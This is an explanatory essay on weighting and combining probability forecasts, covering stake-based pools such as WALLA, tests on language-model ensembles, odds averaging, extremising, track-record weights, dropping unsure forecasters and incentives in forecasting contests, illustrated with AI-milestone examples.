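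Eva and Finn have staked $50 between them, and Dev expects an advantage of 0.118. If he stakes $10, he expects to gain $0.98. A stake of $50 raises this to $2.95, and $500 raises it to $5.36. Each extra dollar staked adds less to his expected gain but always adds something, so Dev should stake as much as the rules allow. If he expected a negative advantage, he would expect to lose money on any stake and should stake nothing.

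Luo and colleagues point out that this makes the stake a yes/no signal, since someone who expects to beat the pool narrowly should stake as much as someone who expects to beat it easily. Real people dislike risk and would often stake less than the maximum, but how much they stake depends on their savings and their tolerance for risk as well as on what they know.

### Making the stake measure an advantage

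The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, which they call WALLA, is a fee that rises with the square of the stake:

Net payout = w × (s − b − cw)

The constant c sets the size of the fee, and the baseline b depends only on the other participants. If A is the advantage that a participant expects, their expected payout is wA − cw². This rises at first and then falls. Its slope is A − 2cw, which is zero when

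w = A / 2c

So the best stake is proportional to the expected advantage, and anyone who expects no advantage should stake nothing.

Say the organiser measures stakes in units of $100 and sets c at 0.5, the value used in the experiments below. Dev's best stake is then 0.118 units, or $11.80, and he expects to gain $0.70. If he staked twice as much, the fee would cancel his whole expected gain. Hal would have to pay a fee of $5,000 on his $1,000 stake, which makes buying influence much less attractive. (It also means that a participant can lose more than their stake, so an organiser would need to cap stakes or collect the fee in advance.)

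A drawback of the fee is that forecasters in an open pool can lower it by splitting one large stake between two names. If Dev staked $5.90 under each of two names, while Eva and Finn kept their stakes of $30 and $20, his expected gain would rise from $0.70 to about $0.90. The Brier betting mechanism gives him no such incentive.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines: the stake-weighted average of the other participants' scores, and the score of their stake-weighted average forecast. The choice hardly matters for Dev, whose best stake is $11.80 with the first and $11.56 with the second. It matters more for the uninformed newcomer who says 50% when two others with equal stakes say 20% and 80%. Under the first baseline, the newcomer's best stake is $9, which still earns about $0.40 whatever happens, and the organiser would be giving weight to a forecast with no knowledge behind it. The second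 baseline removes that profit but loses normality, as the no-arbitrage mechanism does.

The organiser can lose money under either version, but with Brier scores between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1/(4c), however many people join. In this example that is $50, half the largest stake anyone could sensibly choose. A higher c lowers this limit but shrinks everyone's stake in the same proportion.

The stake is still only as good as the participant's estimate of their advantage. If Dev is certain of his own 90% forecast and thinks he can learn nothing from the others' forecasts, his expected advantage is the average squared gap between his forecast and theirs, which measures disagreement. If all three reasoned this way and adjusted their stakes until nobody wanted to change, Dev would stake about $14, Finn $12 and Eva $5. Eva would get the least weight because her forecast is in the middle, even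 though she may know the most. For the stakes to reflect knowledge, participants have to consider how much the others know, and Ivan has to suspect that someone like Gwen is in the pool.

### Tests on language models

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on four small language models from 2024: two general-purpose models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and two with extra medical training, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models' forecasts unchanged and trained a small added network for each model to set a stake based on the model's internal state. Each network used the payouts to learn when its model tended to beat the others.

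They compared WALLA with several other ways of combining the same forecasts. Equal weighting is the simplest. SelfCertainty gives more weight to models with more extreme forecasts, and PackLLM to models that better predict the text of the question. Stacked generalization trains one central network with access to every model's internals, which an organiser dealing with independent competitors could not do.

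The table gives results for the version of WALLA that uses the others' average score as its baseline. The first four columns of results show the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the combined forecast and the correct probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | PubMedQA, one of four identical models sees the relevant abstract | PubMedQA, four different models, one sees a relevant abstract and one an irrelevant one | MedMCQA | MMLU | BayesX, one of four identical models sees the evidence |
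|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 33.0 |
| SelfCertainty | 79.2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 44.0 |
| PackLLM | 85.2 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 30.7 |
| WALLA | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 8.7 |
| Stacked generalization | 87.8 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 6.5 |

PubMedQA contains biomedical research questions, MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. WALLA helped most when one model had information that the others lacked. On MMLU, it beat equal weights by less than two points and scored slightly below the 87.2% that Gemma 2 achieved alone. On a fifth dataset, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it scored 89.9% against 87.4% for equal weights, although the networks had learned to stake using MMLU questions.

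BayesX is a set of artificial forecasting problems in which the better-informed model looks less certain. A model without the evidence often gives one outcome a high probability, and the evidence shows that the odds are closer to even. The informed model is in Gwen's position. SelfCertainty gave it too little weight and ended up 44 points from the correct probabilities, almost as far off as a model with no evidence. WALLA always gave the informed model the largest stake and came within 9 points.

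WALLA did less well with more models. With twelve, eleven of them uninformed, its gap on BayesX grew to 24 points, while stacked generalization's stayed at 8. The informed model still had the largest stake, but the eleven small stakes probably added up.

WALLA's forecasts could also be badly calibrated. In the first PubMedQA test, its stated probabilities were off by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for equal weights. Such errors matter much more when the aim is to publish the chance of an AI milestone than when it is to pick the right answer to an exam question.

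Overconfidence cost the models money. Gemma 2 was badly overconfident on MedMCQA and lost 0.93 units per 100 questions. Calibrating its forecasts lowered its stakes and cut its loss to 0.45.

Luo and colleagues did not test human experts. Their networks were also trained on large sets of questions with known answers, an advantage that people in a pool on AI milestones would lack. An AI researcher who has seen only a handful of forecasts resolve has to guess how they compare with the other forecasters in the pool.

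### A forecast market with a paying client

*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a market in which a client, such as a wind farm that needs to predict its output, posts a question with its own forecast and offers to pay for a better one. Forecasters submit probabilities and stakes. The operator combines the probabilities into one forecast, weighting each by its stake, and gives it to the client before the event.

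Each forecaster's payment has two parts. The first redistributes the stakes as the Brier betting mechanism does, using a score suited to the question. The second divides the client's payment among forecasters who scored better than the client's own forecast, in proportion to stake times score. If the combined forecast is no better than the client's, the client pays nothing.

In an example from Raja and colleagues, three forecasters stake 100 each and score 0.943, 0.845 and 0.483. Their combined forecast scores 0.867. If the worst of them raises their stake to 500, the combined score drops to 0.822. Raja and colleagues take this as a reason to use stakes as weights, because the forecaster who lowered the combined score also loses more money. (They print the larger loss as 41.10, up from 27.40. By their formula it should be 58.71, and 41.10 is the loss for a stake of 200.) But the extra money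 goes to the other two forecasters and doesn't compensate the client, who has already acted on the worse forecast.

Their case study used real wind-power data and four simulated forecasters with equal stakes. Over 24 hours, the combined forecast scored 21.01 in total, and the individual forecasts scored between 20.25 and 21.05. So pooling did almost as well as picking the best forecaster in advance. The study could not show whether people who stake more are more accurate, because the forecasters did not choose their own stakes.

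### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Weights still need a formula to go into. The usual one is the weighted average:

Combined probability = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The main alternative is a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where the odds o are p/(1 − p) and W is the sum of the weights:

Combined odds = o₁^(w₁/W) × o₂^(w₂/W) × … × oₙ^(wₙ/W)

If forecasts of 99% and 50% have equal weights, their average is 74.5%. In odds, the forecasts are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of 99, or about 9.95 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%.

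*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example where the geometric mean is clearly better than the average. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each expert puts almost no probability on the bed they checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the average gives that bed only 50%. The geometric mean gives it about 95%, because one expert's near-zero probability for a bed greatly lowers the combined probability for that bed. Neyman adds that the geometric mean has typically beaten averaging on real forecasts.

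Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds gives extra weight to extreme probabilities, whether they come from evidence or enthusiasm. Suppose one forecaster says 99% and another says 50%. If the first says 99.9% instead, the average rises by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean rises from 91% to 97%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a $50 stake who believes 99% but reports 99.9% has an expected loss of less than a cent from exaggerating. An organiser who combines forecasts geometrically should probably limit how extreme they can be, since a single forecast of 0% would force the combined forecast to 0%.

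The geometric mean fixed much of WALLA's calibration problem. In the PubMedQA test with an irrelevant abstract, it cut the average calibration error from 11.9 to 4.1 points, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.8%. On MedMCQA, the error fell from 7.6 to 2.1 points and accuracy fell by less than one point.

For dates, Raja and colleagues suggest averaging the forecasts at each percentile, so the combined median is the average of everyone's median year. In their equal-stakes example, this scored 0.867, against 0.817 for averaging the probabilities, because it gave a narrower forecast. This method may be the wrong choice for AI timelines. If one expert expects a milestone between 2028 and 2032 and another expects it between 2048 and 2052, averaging their percentiles gives 2038 to 2042, a period both rule out. The method also fails if anyone thinks the milestone may never happen, because some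 of their percentiles have no date.

### Weights from past accuracy

An organiser who distrusts stakes and self-ratings can instead weight forecasters by their past accuracy. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market that bases each forecaster's weight on earlier rounds and allows people to skip some of them.

The best-tested method of this kind is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for expert panels. The organiser first asks each expert test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each answer. The model then scores the expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so an expert whose 90% ranges often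 miss the true answer scores near zero. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and statistical accuracy usually has the larger effect on it because it varies far more between experts.

Nane and Cooke compared this with equal weights across 49 studies. The table shows the median study for each method.

| Weights | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Average percentage error |
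|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| One weight per expert | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65% |
| A separate weight for each question | 0.49 | 0.94 | 55% |
| A separate weight for each question, with a tuned cut-off | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |

These large gains somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them. Nane and Cooke report that tuned weights usually lose a modest amount of statistical accuracy on new questions.

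The third row supports using stated certainty. With a separate weight for each question, experts gain influence where they give narrow ranges and lose it where they give wide ones. Nane and Cooke warn that experts don't always manage this well, but in the median study separate weights reduced the error from 65% to 55%. This may have worked because the experts had already shown how well calibrated they were, a test that would have left Ivan with very little weight to begin with.

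Differences in accuracy between experts in these studies partly reflected skill. The researchers shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to remove any differences in skill. In 38 of the 49 studies, the most accurate real expert had a smaller percentage error than the best one in a typical shuffled panel. But some questions were much harder than others. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

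A short test can therefore be misleading. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes a panel with a single test question. One way of collecting the answers gave more than 90% of the weight to two experts, who then gave opposing answers to the main question.

Using the classical model for yes/no AI milestones would be harder still. Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for performance weights comes from forecasts of quantities, and that judging people on probabilities takes far more test questions. When an expert gives three percentiles for a quantity, the outcome shows roughly how far off they were, but the outcome of a single event shows very little about the quality of a 70% forecast. AI researchers rarely have dozens of resolved forecasts on similar questions.

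Another method uses the record to weight people by their contribution, meaning how much worse the group's average would have scored without them. Suppose the AI system passes its test. The plain average of Dev, Eva and Finn's forecasts scores 0.889. Without Dev it would have scored 0.798, so his contribution is 0.091. Without Eva it would have scored 0.910, so hers is slightly negative, even though she thought a pass was more likely than not. Over many questions, this method rewards people who are right when the others are wrong, and gives no credit to someone who always repeats the average. It needs at least as long a record as the classical model.

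When forecasters have no track record, the organiser can base weights on other measures. Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people by the quality of their reasoning, willingness to change their minds, prior knowledge, width of their ranges and how extreme their forecasts were. Most of these methods beat both the plain average and the median on three datasets, but they performed very similarly to one another. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* describes weights based on what each person expects the others to forecast, and reports better results than existing methods. A WALLA participant has to make a similar prediction about the others when choosing a stake.

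### The median, and pushing the average outwards

The median is the simplest protection against Hal and Ivan because it gives no weight to stakes or to how extreme a forecast is. When Hal joins Dev, Eva and Finn with a $1,000 stake and a 5% forecast, the median falls only from 60% to 55%.

*Predicting replicability* compares several methods of forecasting whether published studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. The plain average of the forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.422, and the median had 0.412. Giving more weight to people whose forecasts varied more from study to study reduced the error to 0.407. The best survey method, with an error of 0.39, was a simple vote, which rounded each forecast to yes or no and used the percentage of yes votes. The final price in a prediction market had an even lower error. Absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts, so it would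 tend to favour the vote, which gave more extreme forecasts than the average did. Brier scores could rank the methods differently.

A theoretical argument also supports making the combined forecast more extreme than the average. Neyman explains it with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each concludes that the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together they then have more evidence for heads than either has alone. Any average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that when forecasts differ, no weighted average of them makes the best use of the forecasters' information.

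The usual correction, called extremising, pushes the combined forecast away from the starting point everyone shared before seeing any evidence. One common version multiplies the average change in log odds from that starting point by a constant. Neyman reports that doubling this change has worked well on real forecasts. With a starting point of 50%, doubling turns an equal-weighted geometric mean of 91% into 99%.

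For Dev, Eva and Finn, the choice of method changes the answer by 25 percentage points.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 60% |
| Plain average | 67% |
| Equal-weighted geometric mean | 70% |
| Stake-weighted average | 73% |
| Stake-weighted geometric mean | 77% |
| Equal-weighted geometric mean, doubled from 50% | 85% |

The last figure depends heavily on the starting point. If all three had started at 10% before looking at the evidence, doubling would give 98%. AI experts don't agree on a starting point for most milestones, so an organiser would have to choose one, and that choice could affect the result more than any of the experts' forecasts.

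*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity (2014)* argues that extremising patches an average that doesn't fit how people form forecasts. Researchers adjust the average until it performs better, but learn little except the size of the adjustment. A follow-up, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity (2015)*, links the right adjustment to how much information the forecasters share. Extremising has generally improved averages, but teams of superforecasters often need little or none, because each member has already used most of what the others know. In data from the same large forecasting project, forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less extremising. This suggests self-ratings contain some information, at least when nobody gains by inflating them.

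AI experts' forecasts probably need little extremising too. The experts read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their evidence overlaps a lot. If they disagree mainly because they assume different things about how AI progress works, there is no extra evidence to combine, and pushing their average towards 0% or 100% would make it overconfident.

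## What happens when unsure participants are dropped?

Unsure participants can drop out of a pool by staking nothing. The organiser can also remove people who say they aren't sure of their forecasts, or remove forecasts close to 50%.

The average can depend heavily on who is dropped. Suppose Gwen and Ivan join Dev, Eva and Finn. Dev says 90%, Eva 60%, Finn and Gwen 50%, and Ivan 95%, so the plain average is 69%. If Finn and Ivan stake nothing because they realise that the others know more, the average of the rest is 67%. Suppose instead that Eva and Finn admit to being unsure, while Ivan claims to be certain after reading his one article. Removing Eva and Finn raises the average to 78%. Removing everyone from 40% to 60% also drops Gwen, the only person who has tested the AI system, and leaves Dev and Ivan with an average of 92.5%.

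### Why a 50% forecast can deserve a large stake

Gwen is unsure whether the system will pass, but she is sure that the chance is about 50%.

Suppose everyone else in Gwen's pool says 95%. She will score 0.75 whatever happens. The others will each score 0.9975 if the system passes and 0.0975 if it fails, so she expects them to average 0.5475, about 0.20 less than her own score. Under the Brier betting mechanism, she should stake as much as the rules allow. Under WALLA, with the same fee as before, her best stake is $20.25, compared with $11.80 for Dev.

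In general, someone who believes the chance is p expects these scores:

Own score = 1 − p(1 − p)

Score of a rival who says q = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is the loss from the uncertainty of the event. Every participant has the same loss from this term, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves an expected advantage of (p − q)², however close p is to 50%. Someone who says 95% when everyone else says 95% expects a high score but no advantage.

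Luo and colleagues say that a more uncertain forecaster expects a lower Brier score and should therefore stake less. This is true only if the forecaster expects everyone else's score to stay the same. If Gwen's belief moved from 95% to 50%, her own expected score would fall by 0.20, but the scores she expects for the others would fall by 0.40.

Some people do say 50% when they mean they have no idea. But an organiser can't tell those people from Gwen, and removing all 50% forecasts pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

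### Who chooses to stay out

Lambert and colleagues analyse who joins a Brier pool when people start from the same beliefs but have different information. Participants must stake an amount between a fixed minimum and maximum. Some may also enjoy betting, and people who value this enjoyment at more than the minimum stake always join. Others join only if they know enough compared with the other participants.

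If the amounts people stake are unrelated to the outcome, each person has three sensible choices. Poorly informed people stay out, unless they enjoy betting enough to stake the minimum. Well-informed people stake the maximum whether or not they enjoy betting.

One departure can cause others. Suppose three people receive independent clues about an event that everyone initially thinks is 50% likely. The clues are right 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, everybody knows this, and each person stakes $10. On average, the person with the 60% clue loses 77 cents, the one with the 80% clue gains 3 cents and the one with the 90% clue gains 73 cents. If the person with the 60% clue leaves, the one with the 80% clue loses 35 cents on average and should leave too, and then the person with the 90% clue has nobody to bet against.

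The organiser loses evidence when unsure participants are dropped. If all three clues point to yes, together they justify a forecast of 98%, but the best clue alone justifies only 90%. Adding $2.50 to the pot would be just enough for all three participants to expect a profit. A sponsor could instead enter the pool as a participant, but Lambert and colleagues warn that a small stake from the sponsor can deter people who know slightly more than the sponsor and much less than their rivals.

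People who stay out of a pool sometimes know more than people who take part. In the earlier example from Lambert and colleagues, one participant knows nothing, forecasts 50% and bets for fun. Another has a clue and stays out whenever it points to yes, which is when they believe the probability is 67%. The pool then keeps the 50% forecast and loses the one based on evidence.

Under WALLA, a person may stake nothing, and so get no weight, only because they agree with everyone else and expect no advantage. If Gwen's tests had pointed to 95% in a pool where everyone else already said 95%, she would have staked nothing, and the organiser would not have learned that the best evidence supported that forecast.

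Participants who stop staking also stop learning whether they should stake, because they can work out the best stake only from a payout, and a stake of zero produces none. Luo and colleagues trained their language models' staking networks in a way that made them slower to drop out. The researchers also expect that changes in models and questions will keep participants from learning exactly when to leave. If participants could learn this perfectly, the pool might end up relying on a single model for each question.

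### Letting people choose their questions

Experiments on trivia questions suggest that people are fairly good at knowing which questions to skip. For *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, Bennett (2020) recruited 166 people online and showed each person 100 two-choice questions in blocks of 20. Some people chose five questions to answer in each block, and a computer chose five at random for the others. A second experiment, with 118 people, added a group who could answer as many questions as they liked.

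| Questions | How people chose | Average share correct, random → chosen | Majority vote correct, random → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 in every 20 | 67% → 79% | 73% → 82.5% |
| Hard | 5 in every 20 | 49% → 57% | 46% → 58.5% |
| Easy, second experiment | 5 in every 20 | 69% → 74% | 78.5% → 76% |
| Easy, second experiment | As many as they liked | 69% → 76% | 78.5% → 82% |

The evidence is strongest for the average share of correct answers in the first and last rows. The second experiment gave only mixed support for choosing five of 20 questions, and neither kind of choice clearly improved its majority votes. Still, participants did use knowledge of their own strengths, choosing 38% to 39% of the questions they found easier than other people did, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

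Bennett also filtered the answers of people who were assigned questions at random, keeping only answers from those who had rated the question as easy. These smaller crowds did better than the full crowd.

In another test, Bennett mixed six questions that had no correct answer with 94 ordinary ones. Leaving the impossible questions blank was a better sign that someone would improve the crowd than scoring well on the ordinary ones. The organiser of an AI pool could catch people like Ivan the same way, by asking about a benchmark that doesn't exist.

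These benefits may not carry over to forecasting, because people can research a question after choosing it. Bennett worked on a team in a geopolitical forecasting competition run by IARPA, a U.S. intelligence research agency. About 600 paid forecasters took part in the team each week, and at first they could choose any open question. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts were on a quarter of the 111 available questions, and some questions had as few as five forecasts after a week.

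The team then made forecasters pick new questions from the ten with the fewest forecasts. Before the change, the team's average squared error was 0.389, worse than a comparison group's 0.349. Afterwards it was 0.319, compared with the comparison group's 0.345. Bennett tested this apparently large improvement statistically and found that the data were equally compatible with no effect.

A popular question gains little from extra forecasts. In a simulation covering just 18 questions, Bennett limited each question to 75 forecasts. This removed about half of all forecasts but raised the average squared error only from 0.378 to 0.381.

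### How platforms treat skipped questions

Platforms without stakes need another way to let people abstain. The simplest is to average each person's scores over the questions they answered, but this discourages good forecasters from attempting hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.90 expects to score lower on any question where they believe the probability is between about 11% and 89%. They can protect their average by skipping such questions, even when they know the exact probability.

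A fairer method compares people who answered the same question. Metaculus does this in its tournaments by adding up Peer scores, so a skipped question adds nothing to an entrant's total. Another option is to give an absent forecaster the group's median score. Suppose the forecaster with the 0.90 average thinks an event is 60% likely and everyone else says 80%. They expect to score 0.76 and the others to score 0.72. Answering would lower their plain average, but they would expect to gain under either comparative method.

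Comparative scores give people little reason to correct small errors. If everyone else gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance, a forecaster who thinks it is practically impossible expects an advantage of only 0.0009, compared with 0.04 in the previous example. An organiser who cares about the difference between 0% and 3% could multiply the points for that question.

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tended to choose to answer more questions than bad forecasters did. Skipping many questions may therefore be a sign of weak forecasting skill, at least when people are free to answer as many as they like.

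### Following the most confident person

The most drastic way to filter by stated certainty is to keep only the most confident person. Koriat (2012) tested this in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, using pairs of people who never spoke to each other. In one experiment, 38 people judged which of two displays contained an odd item and said how sure they were. Koriat paired people of similar accuracy, adjusted for some people always being more confident than others, and used the more confident partner's answer on each trial. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate partner alone. Using the most confident of three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

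The result reversed on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, with some pairs chosen to mislead them. When the majority was right, the more confident partner was correct 85.9% of the time and the more accurate partner 82.5%. When the majority was wrong, those figures fell to 19.9% and 26.6%, and the less confident partner was correct 31.9% of the time.

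Participants were more confident when they chose the popular answer. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had already found this with general knowledge questions. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the popular answer is Sydney.

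Koriat argues that people draw on a shared stock of clues and feel confident when most of the clues that come to mind support the same answer. When people are asked to name Australia's capital, the clues favour Sydney because it is famous, but the capital is Canberra. AI experts also share much of their evidence, so if it is misleading, the most confident experts could be the most mistaken.

Nobody can yet say whether the popular view of AI timelines is right, like the belief that Oslo is Norway's capital, or wrong, like the belief that Sydney is Australia's. In an article from the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asks whether there is any way to tell in advance which kind of problem a group faces. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied repeated judgments by the same person and concluded that, when in doubt, averaging them is safer than always taking the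 most confident one. The same caution seems sensible for groups.

### Small crowds with good records

An organiser who wants fewer forecasters can choose them by past accuracy instead of confidence. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research by Soll and two colleagues, who recommend ranking people by past performance and averaging only the best performers' forecasts. Soll says the method is meant for organisers who could ask 30, 40 or even 100 people. Their work suggests that about five knowledgeable judges are often enough. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also recommends small, select crowds, and finds that prediction markets and polls are equally good at identifying the best forecasters.

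Research on fantasy soccer shows why this may not always work. McAfee and Suri found that small groups chosen for their past results could beat the whole crowd. But in *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?* (2019), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues used social media posts to assemble groups with diverse views. These groups beat those made up of the top 10% or 20% of past performers, possibly because people with the best records share the same blind spots.

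Choosing participants by their track record at least avoids rewarding Ivan for sounding sure. But fantasy soccer players get new results every week, while AI experts may wait decades for a timeline forecast to resolve.

### A constructed panel on AI timelines

A strict rule against wide ranges of possible dates for AGI could remove even a typical expert, because the median LEAP expert's middle 50% range was 26 years wide.

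In an invented example, ten people forecast when AI will reach some milestone. Three are confident that AI will reach it early, three are confident that this won't happen before 2075, and four are unsure.

| | Before 2035 | 2035–2054 | 2055–2074 | 2075 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each early forecaster | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Each late forecaster | 2% | 3% | 5% | 90% |
| Each unsure forecaster | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
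| Average of all ten | 38% | 12% | 12% | 38% |
| Average without the unsure four | 46% | 4% | 4% | 46% |

Removing the unsure forecasters cuts the forecast chance of a date between 2035 and 2074 from 25% to 8%. The remaining forecasters have shown no evidence against those dates. They are just the people who found one of the extremes convincing. Whatever happens, at least half of them will have given the actual outcome a chance of 5% or less.

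Dropping the four unsure participants leaves the median of the combined forecast at the start of 2055, so someone who read only that median wouldn't notice the change. But the median of the individual forecasters' medians becomes very sensitive to a single new member. If an eleventh person with early views joins the full panel, that median is still 2055. If the same person joins the smaller panel, it moves to before 2035, and a newcomer with late views would move it to 2075 or later.

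The combined forecasts can also be scored on whether the milestone arrives before 2035, before 2055 and before 2075. If it arrives between 2035 and 2074, the full panel's average Brier score is 0.82, and the panel without the unsure four scores 0.78. If it arrives earlier or later, the full panel scores 0.74 and the smaller panel 0.75. Dropping the unsure forecasters raises the score slightly if one of the camps is right, but lowers it by about five times as much if both are wrong. In this example, dropping them raises the expected score only if the true chance of a date between 2035 and 2074 is below about 16%.

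WALLA would keep the unsure forecasters but give them less influence. The early camp gives the milestone a 95% chance of arriving before 2055, the late camp 5% and the unsure forecasters 50%. If everyone treats their own belief as correct and the others start with equal stakes, an unsure forecaster expects an advantage of 0.135, while a member of either camp expects 0.36, mostly from thinking the opposite camp is badly wrong. Each camp member would stake nearly three times as much as each unsure forecaster.

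An organiser could reasonably suspect that some of the four unsure panellists just haven't thought about the question. Asking all ten panellists for forecasts that resolve within a year would test this better than the width of their timelines does, and would also show whether the two confident camps are any better calibrated.

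## Do prizes for the top forecasters distort what people report?

Many forecasting tournaments include AI questions that resolve within a year, but the organisers usually pay prizes instead of redistributing stakes. In a Brier pool, every extra hundredth of a point earns a forecaster the same amount, so forecasters maximise their expected earnings by reporting what they believe. If only the winner gets money, a forecaster can increase their expected earnings with any forecast that raises their chance of coming first, even if it lowers their expected score.

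### One question and five similar forecasters

Suppose five people forecast whether an AI system will pass a test, and whoever has the best Brier score wins $1,000. They believe the chance is 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%. If they all report honestly, the person at 72% wins if the system passes, the person at 68% wins if it fails, and the other three cannot win.

Mia believes the probability is 70%. If she reports 73% instead, her expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.7891, but her chance of winning rises from zero to 70%.

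The others can exaggerate too. Suppose all five believe 70% and can respond to each other's forecasts, and a random draw breaks ties. Four of them could end up saying 100% and one 0%. Each of the four then has a 17.5% chance of winning, and the fifth has a 30% chance. Nobody can do better by changing their forecast. The average forecast is 80%, even though everyone believes 70%.

Some contestants do choose their forecasts to win prizes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. He modelled the games and what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prize-winning top five. The sponsor got forecasts designed to win, and Landgraf spent time studying his rivals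 that he could have spent improving his model of the games.

Such distortion may harm the combined forecast less than the individual ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of distorted forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. That makes sense if honest averages are too cautious, as they often are. But an organiser with honest forecasts can make their average more extreme and choose by how much.

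### Do more questions make people honest?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a long contest does not always remove the incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters have long assumed that it does, because luck evens out. Even in a long contest, a forecaster who is much better than everyone else has a reason to be too cautious.

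Say a contest has 25 questions, and Nora knows that each has an 80% chance of going a particular way. Her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If Nora honestly reports 80%, she has a 95.3% chance of winning, because she loses only if nine or more questions go against her. If she reports 65%, her expected score drops from 0.84 to 0.8175 per question, but her chance of winning rises to 99.4% because she can still win with ten misses.

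This incentive becomes very small as questions are added, but Monroe and colleagues show that it does not disappear. With 100 questions, Nora would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, so hedging could hardly help her. Exaggeration by people who expect to lose seems the bigger problem in practice.

The paper also has a more encouraging result for contests between two people. Both will report something close to their beliefs if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. Nobody has worked out how people would behave in a large contest with many questions, even in the simplified setting that Monroe and colleagues study.

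### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, a contest cannot always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. A contest with five entrants has only five possible winners, but each entrant can report infinitely many probabilities. Many different reports must therefore produce the same winner, so the honest one cannot always be strictly better than the rest.

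Their solution is a lottery, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF). With n entrants and one question, each entrant's chance of winning the prize is:

Chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the organiser adjusts it using the same comparison as in Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme. Here are the chances for Dev, Eva and Finn.

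| | Forecast | Chance of prize if milestone reached | Chance of prize if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 90% | 39.8% | 16.5% |
| Eva | 60% | 32.3% | 39.0% |
| Finn | 50% | 27.8% | 44.5% |

If the prize went to the best score, Eva could never win with an honest forecast, because Dev would beat her if the system reached the milestone and Finn would beat her if it didn't. Under ELF, she believes she has a 35% chance of winning. Dev believes he has a 37.5% chance, which would fall to 37.2% if he claimed to be certain.

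ELF also needs weaker assumptions than the Brier betting mechanism. Dev should report his forecast honestly even if seeing Eva's would change his mind. His attitude to risk doesn't matter either, since there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance. For contests with several questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster will almost certainly win if there are enough independent questions.

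But "enough" can mean a very large number of questions. Suppose one of 100 entrants is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster wins one lottery on average, but about three times in four, at least one of the other 99 wins three or more.

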